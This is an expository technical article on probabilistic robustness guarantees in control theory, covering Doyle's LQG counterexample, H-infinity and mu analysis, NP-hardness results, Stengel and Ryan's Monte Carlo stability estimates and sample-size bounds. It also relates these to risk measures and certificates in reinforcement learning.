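# Probabilistic robustness guarantees in control theory and their transfer to reinforcement learning

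## Controllers, policies and three kinds of guarantee

Control theory is the study of how to steer a system toward a wanted behaviour by measuring what it does and adjusting its inputs. Designers work from a model of the system, which is always somewhat wrong. Robust control, which took shape in the late 1970s, studies controllers that work despite the model's errors. In classical robust control, a controller must work for every error in an assumed set, while in probabilistic robust control it must work for all but a small, stated fraction of cases. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, has the same difficulty because the conditions of use differ from the conditions of training. Researchers in reinforcement learning have adopted both ideas, often under other names.

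### One car, several masses

Engineers call the system under control the plant. Take a car with cruise control on a straight road. To a first approximation its speed $v$ obeys

$$m\,\frac{dv}{dt} = u - Bv + w,$$

where $m$ is the mass, $u$ the engine force, $B$ a drag coefficient, and $w$ whatever else pushes the car, such as a hill or a gust. This is a first-order system: a single changing number, the speed, describes its condition.

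*Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) uses the word feedback for any arrangement in which two dynamical systems influence each other. Here the car and its controller form a closed loop, because the speed determines the engine force and the engine force changes the speed. The simplest controller sets $u = K(r - v)$, where $r$ is the desired speed and $K$ is a number called the gain. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the speed of such a car on level ground settles at $rK/(B+K)$, with a time constant (the time it takes to close about 63% of the gap to its final speed) of $m/(B+K)$.

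For example, with $B = 50$ and $K = 950$ newtons per metre per second, a driver who asks for 30 m/s gets 28.5 m/s. Raising the gain $K$ to 2950 gives 29.5 m/s, so a designer has a reason to raise it.

The higher gain can become dangerous when a computer controls the car's speed. Suppose the computer reads the speed once a second (slow for a real car, but it keeps the arithmetic easy) and holds the engine force constant between readings. Each second then multiplies any deviation from the settled speed by roughly $1 - (B+K)/m$. The loop is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1, because deviations then die out. Åström and Murray describe stability as bounded disturbances giving bounded errors. At the higher gain, a 2000 kg car has a factor of −0.5 and is stable, but a 1000 kg car has a factor of −2, so every deviation doubles and changes sign each second until the engine reaches its limits.

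A designer who believed that the car weighed 2000 kg would have found nothing wrong with the higher gain. This mistake is a model error, and it can make the system unstable even though the controller works as designed. Feedback can also compensate for such errors. Åström and Murray show a cruise control that also responds to the accumulated speed error and brings the car from 25 to 30 m/s within about 5 seconds for any mass between 1000 and 3000 kg. The range of masses that a designer assumes to be possible is the uncertainty set.

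### The same loop as a decision process

Reinforcement learning uses different terms for this loop. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, notes that the controller is called the agent, the plant the environment, and the control signal the action. At each time step, the agent receives the state $S_t$ and chooses an action $A_t$. One step later, it receives a numerical reward $R_{t+1}$ and the next state $S_{t+1}$. A function $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state and reward. If these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP).

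A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's aim is a large return, the sum of future rewards

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots,$$

in which the discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

For the car, the state is the speed, the action is the engine force, random gusts make the next speed uncertain, and the reward could be minus the squared gap between actual and desired speed. The control law $u = K(r - v)$ is then a deterministic policy. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021), a survey that covers both fields, uses "policy" as shorthand for "control policy".

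The correspondence is not perfect, though. Control engineers first check that the loop is stable and only then consider how well it performs. An MDP has no separate stability requirement, so stability matters only as far as the rewards reflect it. With γ = 0.95, a penalty 100 steps ahead enters the return at about 0.6% of its size, so a policy can score well and still drift toward failure. Control engineers also usually minimise a cost, whereas reinforcement learning maximises a reward. Below, cost means the negative of the return.

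### Not knowing the system, and noise within it

The car has two sources of uncertainty. The designer may not know its mass, and gusts push it about whatever its mass is. *R2L* (2025), a paper on reliable reinforcement learning, likewise distinguishes epistemic uncertainty about the true state of the world from randomness intrinsic to the process. If the mass is unknown, the designer faces a family of MDPs, one for each possible mass, and doesn't know which is the real one. The effect of gusts is already included in the probabilities $p$ of each MDP.

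Suppose someone reports that a car has a 1% chance of failure per trip. If gusts cause the failures, independently on each trip, a car that makes 100 trips has a 63% chance of failing at least once. If instead 1% of cars have a mass that the controller can't handle, a given car has a 99% chance of never failing and a 1% chance of failing on all 100 trips. The failure rate per trip is the same in both cases, but an owner or a regulator would want to know which case applies.

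Measurement can reduce uncertainty about the car's mass, but it can't remove the randomness in next week's gusts. A driver can weigh the car, and a controller can estimate the mass from how the car accelerates. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) surveys methods that use this difference. They keep a probability distribution over the unknown parameters of the MDP, update it with experience, and choose actions that take the remaining uncertainty into account.

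### Every case, the average case, most cases

A worst-case guarantee holds for every member of the uncertainty set. For the car with masses from 1000 to 3000 kg, stability in every case requires $B + K$ below 2000, which rules out the gain of 2950. For disturbances, the designer similarly sets bounds and computes the largest cost that any permitted sequence could cause. The H-infinity norm, which measures how strongly a loop can amplify a disturbance, is the best-known quantity of this type. Wang and Chapman credit the worst-case approach with great success in aerospace and give three conditions for using it: the designer must know the bounds with enough certainty, the bounds must not change unexpectedly, and the resulting policy must not be too cautious to apply.

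An average guarantee bounds the expected cost. Expected cost is the usual objective in reinforcement learning, and it lets good outcomes offset bad ones. In Sutton and Barto's example, a can-collecting robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 each time its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it. Ignoring discounting, three extra cans exactly offset one rescue, which may be acceptable when the task is collecting cans.

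Under a probabilistic guarantee, a requirement holds with probability at least 1 − ε for a stated distribution of cases. *Fast Universal Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (2008) presents this as a sometimes acceptable alternative to a worst-case guarantee. The violation probability ε is the chance that a newly drawn case breaks the requirement, and it depends on the distribution. At the gain of 2950, the car is unstable for masses up to 1500 kg. If masses are uniform between 1000 and 3000 kg, ε is 25%. If half the cars on the road weigh less than 1500 kg, ε is at least 50%, even though the controller and the uncertainty set are the same.

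The same paper defines the probabilistic robustness margin as the largest radius of error at which the requirement still holds with probability at least 1 − ε. At this gain, the car always meets the requirement if its mass is less than 500 kg from the expected 2000 kg. For ε = 5% and masses uniform over the interval, the probabilistic margin is about 555 kg.

### Why a sampled guarantee needs two numbers

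You can work out ε by hand when there is one uncertain parameter, but with many, exact answers are often impractical to compute. In *Constrained Optimal Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms*, Chen and Zhou (2008) start from the fact that many worst-case robustness problems are NP-hard, which in practice means that computing time can grow extremely fast with the size of the problem. They instead draw parameter values at random and test each draw, which is called a scenario.

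But a random sample can be lucky. At the gain of 2950 a quarter of all cars are unstable, and yet an engineer who tests ten randomly drawn cars has a 5.6% chance of seeing no failure at all. So a statement about ε that rests on samples is itself only probably true, and it needs a second number for how probably. Chen and Zhou call 1 − ε the accuracy and 1 − δ the confidence. The guarantee takes a nested form,

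$$\Pr\{\,V \le \varepsilon\,\} \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $V$ is the true violation probability. The inner inequality concerns future cases. The outer probability concerns the sample that the engineer happened to draw.

If the true violation probability were 5%, ninety independent tests would all pass with probability $0.95^{90}$, or just under 1%. If it were higher, ninety passes would be even less likely. An engineer who sees ninety passes can therefore state with 99% confidence that the violation probability is at most ε = 5%.

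For a single future car, the two numbers can more or less be merged, since its chance of failure, counting the randomness of the sample, is at most ε + δ. For a manufacturer that ships 10,000 cars, the merged number is misleading. If the bound is right, at most about 500 of them fail. There is also a 1% chance that the sample was unrepresentative and the bound is wrong for the whole fleet at once. Neither number covers distribution shift, in which the cars on the road come from a different distribution than the cars in the test.

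### How bad a failure is

These guarantees count failures regardless of severity, so a dented bumper counts the same as a fatal crash. Wang and Chapman point out that a probability is the expected value of a variable that equals 1 when the harmful event happens and 0 otherwise.

A system might have a cost of 0 with probability 0.99 and 100 with probability 0.01. The mean cost is 1 and the worst case is 100, and neither is much help to someone who worries about rare losses but can't plan for the maximum every time. Several risk measures lie between the mean and the worst case.

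Value at risk (VaR) is a percentile of the cost. The 95% VaR is the lowest level that the cost stays at or below with probability at least 0.95. Here it is 0, since the cost is 0 in 99% of cases. An upper bound on VaR is a probabilistic guarantee, because the 95% VaR is at most $z$ exactly when the cost exceeds $z$ with probability at most 5%. A requirement that something hold with at least a given probability is called a chance constraint.

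Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction α of cases. With α = 5%, the worst cases consist of the 1% that cost 100 and another 4% that cost nothing, so CVaR is 20. Many descriptions define CVaR as the mean of the costs above the VaR, which would give 100 here. That shortcut needs a distribution without a jump at the VaR. The definition that always works, which appears in Wang and Chapman and also in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024), is

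$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \inf_{s}\Big\{ s + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,E[\max(Z - s,\, 0)] \Big\}.$$

For this cost $Z$ the minimum lies at $s = 0$, and the formula gives 1/0.05 = 20.

Entropic risk is $(1/\theta)\log E[\exp(\theta Z)]$. The exponential inflates large costs before the averaging, and the logarithm returns the result to the original units. In the example, it is about 18.1 at θ = 0.05 and 90.8 at θ = 0.5. It falls to the mean as θ shrinks toward 0 and climbs toward the worst case as θ grows. Wang and Chapman scale the formula differently, so that a negative θ means aversion to risk. They also note that entropic risk is commonly read as the mean plus a multiple of the variance, which is valid when θ times the variance is small. This approximation breaks down for rare, large losses like the one in the example, where it gives 3.5 at θ = 0.05, about a fifth of the true value.

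Now let the failure cost 1000 instead of 100 and leave its probability alone.

| Measure | Failure costs 100 | Failure costs 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 95% VaR | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 1 | 10 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 20 | 200 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.05 | 18.1 | 908 |
| Worst case | 100 | 1000 |

The probability of failure and the VaR do not change. CVaR grows in proportion to the loss. Entropic risk grows fifty-fold, so the choice of θ depends heavily on the units of the cost, whereas α is a fraction of cases. CVaR and entropic risk can also be written as the worst mean cost over altered probabilities, which connects them to worst-case guarantees.

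These ideas reached reinforcement learning in two ways. The first changes the training objective to minimise entropic risk, a percentile or CVaR instead of the mean. Wang and Chapman report that entropic risk, the exponential form, was the usual choice until the early 2000s and that CVaR has become more common since. The second can leave the objective unchanged. It tests the finished policy on randomly drawn cases to compute a certificate, which consists of a bound on the policy's probability of failure, the confidence in that bound and the assumptions behind it.

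## From worst-case analysis to the probability of instability, 1978 to 1998

In the mid-1970s the leading theory of control design was linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. For a plant that obeys linear differential equations and has Gaussian noise, it gives the controller that minimizes the expected total of squared errors and squared control effort. In this controller, a Kalman filter estimates the plant's state from noisy measurements, and a fixed set of gains turns the estimate into a control input.

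The first attempts to use LQG theory on realistic problems went badly. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recall a study in which an LQG controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft concluded that designers needed "common sense pragmatic techniques" to repair what the theory produced. LQG theory guarantees the lowest average cost when the plant matches the model, but it provides no guarantees when the plant differs even slightly.

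### An optimal controller without a margin

Engineers measure a control loop's tolerance to model error by its stability margins. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the real effect of the control input may differ from the modelled effect before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the amount of extra phase lag the loop can tolerate. Linear-quadratic controllers have large margins when they measure the whole state directly and so need no Kalman filter to estimate it. According to Safonov and Fan, P. K. Wong proved in 1975 that these controllers tolerate a 50% loss of gain and any increase, and a year later Safonov and Athans showed that they also tolerate phase shifts of up to 60 degrees. These results left open whether any of this tolerance remains when a filter has to estimate the state.

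Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that none of it is guaranteed. The abstract reads, in full, "There are none." His counterexample is a plant with two states,

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v,$$

where $u$ is the control input, $y$ the measurement, and $w$ and $v$ are noise. Without control the plant is unstable. The optimal controller multiplies both estimated states by the same number $f$, and the optimal filter corrects both estimates by the same number $d$. These are $f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}$ and $d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}$, where $q$ is the weight on state errors relative to control effort and $\sigma$ is the intensity of the disturbance.

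Now suppose that the real actuator multiplies every command by a factor $h$, while the filter assumes $h = 1$. Doyle worked out the polynomial whose roots determine the stability of the loop. Two of its coefficients must be positive, which means that $h$ has to satisfy

$$1 - \frac{d+f-4}{2df} \;<\; h \;<\; 1 + \frac{1}{df}.$$

When $f$ and $d$ are both close to 4, their smallest value, this allows factors from 0.875 to 1.0625. When both are 100, it allows only 0.9902 to 1.0001, so an actuator that is 0.02% too strong makes the loop unstable. Since $f$ and $d$ have no upper limit, no margin, however small, holds for every LQG design.

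A designer raises $f$ by penalizing control effort lightly, and raises $d$ by assuming strong disturbances. Doyle remarks that engineers had often used these same adjustments as a rough way to make a design less sensitive. He advises LQG designers to test the margins of each design, as their predecessors had always done.

### The worst case as a gain

If optimality doesn't bring robustness, the designer has to ask for robustness separately, and for that the designer needs a way to measure it. The H-infinity norm, which George Zames brought into control theory in 1981, is the usual choice. For a stable linear system $G$ it is

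$$\|G\|_\infty = \sup_\omega \bar\sigma\big(G(j\omega)\big).$$

The matrix $G(j\omega)$ gives the response to a sine wave of frequency $\omega$, and $\bar\sigma$, the largest singular value, is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The norm is therefore the greatest amplification over all frequencies and all combinations of inputs. In the cruise control example, now with continuous measurement, the amplification from a push on the car to its speed is greatest at frequency zero, where it equals $1/(B+K)$. If $B + K = 1000$, a steady push of 100 newtons changes the speed by 0.1 m/s, and no oscillating push of the same amplitude has a larger lasting effect.

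To apply this to model errors, an engineer splits the loop into a known part $M$ and an unknown error $\Delta$, which feed each other. If both are stable and

$$\|M\|_\infty\,\|\Delta\|_\infty < 1,$$

a signal shrinks on every trip around the loop, and the loop is stable. This is the small-gain condition. Suppose the engine delivers $1 + \Delta$ times the force that the controller commands. For $K = 950$ and $B = 50$, the known part has norm 0.95, so the condition covers errors up to about 105% of the commanded force. In one direction this limit is exact, since an engine that pushes slightly the wrong way can just cancel the drag. In the other direction an engine five times too strong would do no harm in this simple model, but the condition doesn't cover it. Only the size of $\Delta$ enters the condition, because $\Delta$ may also contain delays and other dynamics that the model omits.

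The condition becomes more cautious still when there are several errors and the designer knows where each one enters. Suppose that at some frequency

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 10 \\ 0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta = \begin{pmatrix} \delta_1 & 0 \\ 0 & \delta_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $\bar\sigma(M) = 10$, so the small-gain condition covers errors only up to 0.1. But the loop reaches the edge of instability only when $\det(I - M\Delta) = 1 - \delta_1\delta_2$ is zero, which can't happen while both errors are smaller than 1. The condition is ten times too strict because it also allows for an error that links the two channels, which the designer knows is absent.

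The structured singular value μ takes the known structure into account. In the form that Braatz, Young and colleagues, in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation*, use, it is

$$\mu_\Delta(M) = \frac{1}{\min\{\bar\sigma(\Delta) : \det(I - M\Delta) = 0\}},$$

where the minimum runs over errors with the permitted structure, and μ is 0 if no such error makes the determinant vanish. In the example μ is 1. A loop tolerates every structured error smaller than $1/\mu$, with μ taken at its peak over all frequencies. The entries of $\Delta$ can be real numbers, which suit physical parameters such as a mass, or complex ones, which suit unmodelled dynamics.

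Changing units suggests a way to compute μ. If a new unit makes the second signal in the example ten times larger numerically, the entries 10 and 0.1 of $M$ both become 1, and $\bar\sigma(M)$ falls from 10 to 1. The physical system is the same, so 1 is also a valid upper bound on μ, and here it equals μ. The smallest value over all such scalings is always an upper bound on μ, and finding it is a convex problem, which computers can solve efficiently. Safonov and Fan credit Doyle with proving in 1982 that the best scaling gives μ exactly for up to three complex uncertainties.

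### What is hard to compute, and what isn't

Computing μ exactly was difficult for systems with many uncertain real parameters, and results from 1993 and 1994 explained why by showing that several robustness questions are NP-hard. If any NP-hard problem could be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, then so could every problem in the class NP. This class includes scheduling and routing problems for which computer scientists have sought fast algorithms for decades without success. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for any NP-hard problem.

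Poljak and Rohn (1993), in *Checking robust nonsingularity is NP-hard*, considered square matrices $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_k$ with rational entries. They proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether

$$A_0 + r_1 A_1 + \dots + r_k A_k$$

is nonsingular for every choice of $r_1, \dots, r_k$ between 0 and 1. A singular matrix has an eigenvalue of zero, which for the matrix of a control system lies on the border of instability. Nemirovskii (1993), in *Several NP-hard problems arising in robust stability analysis*, proved the corresponding result for stability itself. Given an interval for each entry of a square matrix, it is NP-hard to decide whether every matrix within the intervals is stable. He proved the same for nonsingularity, for having a norm of at most 1 and, among symmetric matrices, for having no negative eigenvalue.

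Braatz and colleagues then showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether μ is at least $k$, that is, whether some permitted error of size $1/k$ can destabilise the loop. They started from a known NP-hard problem, maximising a quadratic function over a box when the function curves up in some directions and down in others. They rewrote the sides of the box as uncertain parameters and the function as a performance requirement, so a fast method for μ would also solve the quadratic problem. The proof covers errors that are all real and errors that mix real parameters with unmodelled dynamics. The mixed case matters most in practice, since every real plant has some dynamics that its model omits. The proof does not cover purely complex errors, which Toker and Özbay took up in 1995.

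Controller design can also be computationally hard. *NP-hardness of some linear control design problems* proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a family of matrices with some entries free to vary between −1 and 1 contains a stable member. Such a family can represent a designer's choices when each feedback gain must lie within a given interval.

The car is still an easy problem because it has one uncertain mass, and the theorems concern how computing time grows as the problem gets larger. Some large problems are also easy. If the coefficients of a polynomial vary independently, each within its own interval, Kharitonov's 1978 theorem shows that checking four of the polynomials is enough to determine whether all of them are stable. Young and Doyle found an exact solution for μ when $M$ has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row.

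The hardness theorems are also worst-case statements. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *A survey of computational complexity results in systems and control*, point out that complexity theory measures an algorithm by its slowest run over all inputs of a given size, so an algorithm can be rated slow because of a few inputs even if it is fast on most. The theorems therefore do not show that a particular aircraft is too hard to analyze, and Braatz and colleagues expected approximate methods to work well on typical problems.

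Those methods bound μ from above with the scalings described earlier, and from below by searching for a damaging error. Young and Doyle's *Computation of µ with real and complex uncertainties* describes a search algorithm that yields a valid lower bound whenever it converges. If the bounds on μ are 0.8 and 1.25, every error smaller than 1/1.25 = 0.8 is harmless, and some error of size 1/0.8 = 1.25 is not. A designer who needs a worst-case guarantee has to treat 0.8 as the limit, although the true limit may be over 50% larger. Designing to the lower limit may require a slower controller or parts with tighter tolerances. Control engineers call this excess caution conservatism.

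The gap between the bounds does not always close. Young and Doyle, in *Properties of the mixed μ problem and its bounds*, conclude that the techniques of the time could guarantee easy computation for large problems only when μ equals its upper bound, which is not true in general. For some problems, the error can be bounded in advance. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) studied how far the entries of a matrix can vary while all the resulting systems share one quadratic Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every trajectory. They give a computable lower bound on this limit that is too low by at most a factor of π/2, about 1.57. But the systems can all be stable without sharing such a function, so the bound may fall short of the true limit of stability by a larger factor.

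### Counting unstable cases

Robert Stengel and Laura Ryan (later Laura Ray), engineers at Princeton, estimated how likely the loop is to be unstable instead of bounding the worst case. Stengel had already applied the idea to the flight control of the Space Shuttle. In 1989, their *Stochastic Robustness of Linear Control Systems* described a procedure that needs little more than a random-number generator and an eigenvalue routine.

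1. Write the matrices of the plant as functions of the uncertain parameters $p$, and choose a probability distribution for $p$.
2. Draw a value of $p$ at random.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of the closed loop, $F(p) - G(p)\,C\,H(p)$. Here $F$ describes the plant's own dynamics, $G$ the effect of the inputs, $H$ the outputs and $C$ the fixed gains of the controller.
4. Count the draw as unstable if any eigenvalue has a positive real part, since the corresponding motion grows exponentially.
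5. Repeat this $J$ times and divide the number of unstable draws, $x$, by $J$.

The result is an estimate of the probability of instability. Because each draw has only two possible outcomes, the count follows a binomial distribution. Ryan and Stengel, in *Stochastic Stability and Performance Robustness of Linear Multivariable Systems*, use this to attach an interval from $L$ to $U$, whose ends solve

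$$\sum_{j=0}^{x-1}\binom{J}{j}L^j(1-L)^{J-j} = 1 - \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \sum_{j=0}^{x}\binom{J}{j}U^j(1-U)^{J-j} = \frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

For a 95% interval, α is 0.05. An engineer would see $x$ or fewer unstable draws only 2.5% of the time if the true probability of instability were $U$, and $x$ or more only 2.5% of the time if it were $L$.

Stengel and Ryan tried the procedure on Doyle's plant, using 3,500 draws of the actuator factor $h$. They compared a controller and filter with gains of 4 with a pair that had gains of 100. For each pair, they centred the distribution of $h$ on the interval that Doyle's condition allows.

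| Distribution of $h$ | Gains of 4 | Gains of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, spread scaled to each interval | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Uniform over each interval | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Gaussian, spread of the first case for both | 0.48 | 0.96 |

The estimate of 0.27 is easy to check. Doyle's condition is necessary for stability but not sufficient, and with gains of 4 the loop is stable only for $h$ between 0.9243 and 1.0625. About 26% of the interval from 0.875 to 1.0625 lies outside that range, which agrees with the estimate.

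The high-gain controller looks more robust in the first two rows of the table, although Doyle's analysis showed the reverse. It looks that way because it was tested on much smaller errors, from an interval about nineteen times narrower. When both controllers are tested with the same spread of errors, the high-gain one fails in 96% of cases. As in the car example, the result depends on the assumed distribution, and how to choose that distribution later became a research topic.

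Doyle had suggested that adding fictitious noise during filter design might restore robustness. Stengel and Ryan tested this on the low-gain case. The controller fully recovered the margins it would have without a filter only when the noise-scaling parameter exceeded 10,000, but its estimated probability of instability was already zero above 100. A designer who accepts the assumed distribution of $h$ would therefore not need to recover the margins fully. Still, zero failures in 3,500 draws is compatible with a true probability of up to about 0.09%, at 95% confidence.

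The same counting works for any requirement that a computer can check. Ryan and Stengel applied it to a flexible robot arm with 14 uncertain parameters, most of them uniform within 25% of their nominal values. None of 50,000 draws was unstable. They also checked whether the eigenvalues stayed within a region that ensures adequate speed and damping, and estimated the probability of leaving it at 0.0147, with a 95% interval from 0.0136 to 0.0158.

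In *Stochastic Robustness*, Ray analyzed a twin-jet transport with 22 uncertain parameters and a controller that follows flight-path angle commands. The estimated probability was 0.034 (interval 0.0199 to 0.0539) that the response strayed outside its prescribed envelope, and 0.502 (interval 0.457 to 0.547) that the elevator reached its 30-degree limit. Intervals this wide correspond to about 500 draws. A check of stability alone wouldn't have revealed how often the elevator reached its limit. In *Application of stochastic robustness to aircraft control systems*, Ray and Stengel (1991) used the method to compare three controllers for an aircraft with forward-swept wings.

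### How many samples are enough

Stengel and Ryan worried about the number of draws. They reasoned that a Monte Carlo analysis with ten uniform parameters would need more than 10 billion evaluations to match a grid of ten values per parameter, and that 10,000 draws correspond to fewer than three values per parameter. This reasoning correctly describes how densely the draws cover the parameter space, but it greatly overestimates the number needed to estimate a probability.

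Let $p$ now stand for the true probability that a fixed controller breaks a requirement, and $\hat p$ for the fraction of $N$ independent draws in which it does. Write $Z_i = 1$ if draw $i$ fails and $Z_i = 0$ otherwise. For any $s > 0$, Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr\{\hat p - p \ge \varepsilon\} \le e^{-sN\varepsilon}\,\Big(E\big[e^{s(Z_i - p)}\big]\Big)^N \le e^{-sN\varepsilon + Ns^2/8}.$$

The last step uses Hoeffding's lemma, which bounds the expectation by $e^{s^2/8}$ for any variable that ranges over an interval of length 1. The bound is smallest at $s = 4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. An error in the other direction has the same bound, so the chance of an error of ε or more is at most $2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. To keep this below δ, it is enough to take

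$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

In this formula ε is the permitted error of the estimate. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, $N$ is 72,544. $N$ doesn't depend on the number of uncertain parameters, because each draw contributes a single 0 or 1 however many parameters it contains. More parameters can still make each evaluation slower.

The formula must hold for every possible $p$, including the least favourable value of one half, so it requires more draws than necessary when failures are rare. For the robot arm, 50,000 draws gave an interval of about ±0.0011. The formula would require about 1.5 million draws to guarantee that accuracy in advance at 95% confidence.

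Another question needs far fewer samples. Suppose an engineer wants a level of cost, or of some norm, that future cases will seldom exceed. Let $u(q)$ be that quantity for the parameter values $q$. The engineer draws $N$ values of $q$ and keeps the largest result, $\hat u_N$. If $u$ has a continuous distribution, some level has a probability of exactly ε of being exceeded. The largest result is too low only if all $N$ draws fall below that level. Each does so with probability $1 - \varepsilon$, so together they do so with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. This is at most δ when

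$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\big(1/(1-\varepsilon)\big)}.$$

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, $N$ is 1,375. The ninety test passes in the earlier car example come from the same formula, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

Chen and Zhou (2008), in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control*, first submitted in 1997, credit this result independently to Tempo, Bai and Dabbene and to Khargonekar and Tikku. Both groups presented it at a conference in 1996. Tempo, Bai and Dabbene (1997), in *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, list the worst-case H-infinity norm and μ among its uses. An engineer can draw 1,375 plants, compute the norm of each closed loop, and state with confidence $1 - 10^{-6}$ that at most 1% of plants have a norm above the largest found.

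The table below gives the two sample sizes for several requirements.

| ε | δ | Estimate a probability within ε | Find a level exceeded with probability at most ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 726 | 132 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 72,544 | 1,375 |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 7,254,329 | 13,809 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻¹² | 141,621 | 2,750 |

Making ε ten times smaller multiplies the first number by 100 and the second by about 10. Higher confidence, meaning a smaller δ, increases both numbers only slowly because they depend on δ logarithmically. By comparison, a grid with 10 points in each of 20 parameters has $10^{20}$ points, and a computer checking a billion points per second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all.

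Chen and Zhou showed that the second formula remains valid when the distribution of $u$ has jumps, and that no smaller number of samples suffices when the distribution is continuous. They also considered ignoring the most extreme samples, so that a few unusual plants don't determine the design. With 8,000 samples and ε = 0.001, the largest value is a valid level with confidence 99.97%, and by their formula the second largest is valid with confidence 99.70%. Their own example gives a confidence of 99.95% for the 7,900th smallest value, which must be a mistake, because about 1.25% of all cases exceed that value and the requirement allows only 0.1%.

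Both formulas assume that the engineer fixed the controller before drawing the samples. A controller chosen because it did well on those samples will tend to perform better on them than on new ones, so a guarantee for it needs a different argument.

### What the sampled maximum can miss

The largest sampled value can be far below the true maximum even when the guarantee holds. Suppose a cost depends on one parameter, uniform between 0 and 1. The cost is 1 everywhere except in an interval of width 0.0001, where it is 100. The probability that 1,375 independent draws all miss that interval is $0.9999^{1375}$, or about 87%. If they do, the engineer reports a level of 1, although the true maximum is 100. The guarantee is still correct because only 0.01% of cases exceed 1, well within the permitted 1%.

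With many parameters, a dangerous region can span a wide range of each parameter and still be improbable. Suppose 20 parameters are independent and uniform, and the cost is high whenever all of them lie in the upper half of their ranges. This region has probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. A sample of 1,375 draws has a 99.9% chance of missing it, while a single test with every parameter at its maximum would find it.

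Random sampling estimates the probability of failure, which is easier than determining whether any permitted case fails. The theorems of Poljak and Rohn, Nemirovskii, and Braatz and colleagues concern the harder problem, so sampling does not get around them. If one failing case in a million is still too many, an engineer needs either far more samples or a method that deliberately searches for bad cases, as the algorithms for lower bounds on μ do.

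## Designing controllers from random samples of the uncertainty, since 1996

Most engineers need to choose a controller, and sampled plants are a natural guide. The randomized methods of 1996 were already a step in this direction. *Probabilistic solutions to some NP-hard matrix problems* (Vidyasagar and Blondel, 2001) recounts that Khargonekar and Tikku and the group around Tempo also used random search to look for a controller of a given order that stabilizes a given plant. But the sample sizes for a fixed controller no longer apply once the samples influence which controller is chosen.

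### Choosing a controller on its own test cases

If a fixed controller passes all ninety of its tests, we can say with 99% confidence that its violation probability is at most 5%. Suppose an engineer instead tries 1,000 candidate controllers on the same ninety cars, and every candidate fails for 6% of cars in general. Each candidate passes all ninety tests with probability $0.94^{90}$, about 0.4%, so on average about four of the thousand pass. If the engineer picks one of these and claims that its violation probability is at most 5%, the claim is false. Each test was sound, but choosing a controller by its results on those tests favours candidates that passed by luck.

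For a finite list of $M$ controllers, the engineer can fix this by running more tests. The chance that at least one bad controller passes all $N$ tests is at most $M(1-\varepsilon)^N$, so the engineer needs 225 tests instead of 90. But if a gain can take any value in an interval, the list is infinite and this bound gives no guarantee.

### A guarantee for every controller at once

Mathukumalli Vidyasagar found an answer in statistical learning theory, which studies when results on a sample carry over to new cases. He required uniform convergence, meaning that the observed failure rates of all controllers in the family are simultaneously close to their true rates. An engineer can then choose a controller from the family by any method and trust its observed failure rate.

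Whether this happens depends on how flexible the family is. The family "shatters" a set of plants if, for every subset, some controller works for the plants in that subset and fails for the rest. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set of plants that the family can shatter. In the cruise control example, a car of mass $m$ is stable when $B + K < 2m$, so any gain that stabilizes a light car also stabilizes a heavier one. The family can therefore shatter one car but not two, and its VC dimension is 1.

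For a family of VC dimension at most $v$, Vidyasagar and Blondel give the bound

$$\Pr\{\text{some observed rate is off by more than } \varepsilon\} \;\le\; 4\left(\frac{2eN}{v}\right)^{v} e^{-N\varepsilon^2/8}.$$

The factor in brackets measures how many different patterns of success and failure the family can produce on $N$ plants. It grows only as a power of $N$, and the exponential eventually overwhelms it. The whole bound falls below δ when

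$$N \ge \max\left\{\frac{16}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{4}{\delta},\; \frac{32\,v}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{32e}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}.$$

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this requires about 134,000 sampled cars for the single gain of the cruise control. Vidyasagar and Blondel also treat matrices of feedback gains. For a plant with $n$ states, $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs, they bound the VC dimension by $2n^2\log_2[2en^2(n+1)]$. For $n = 2$, the design has four gains and the bound is 48, which raises the requirement to about 6.4 million sampled plants.

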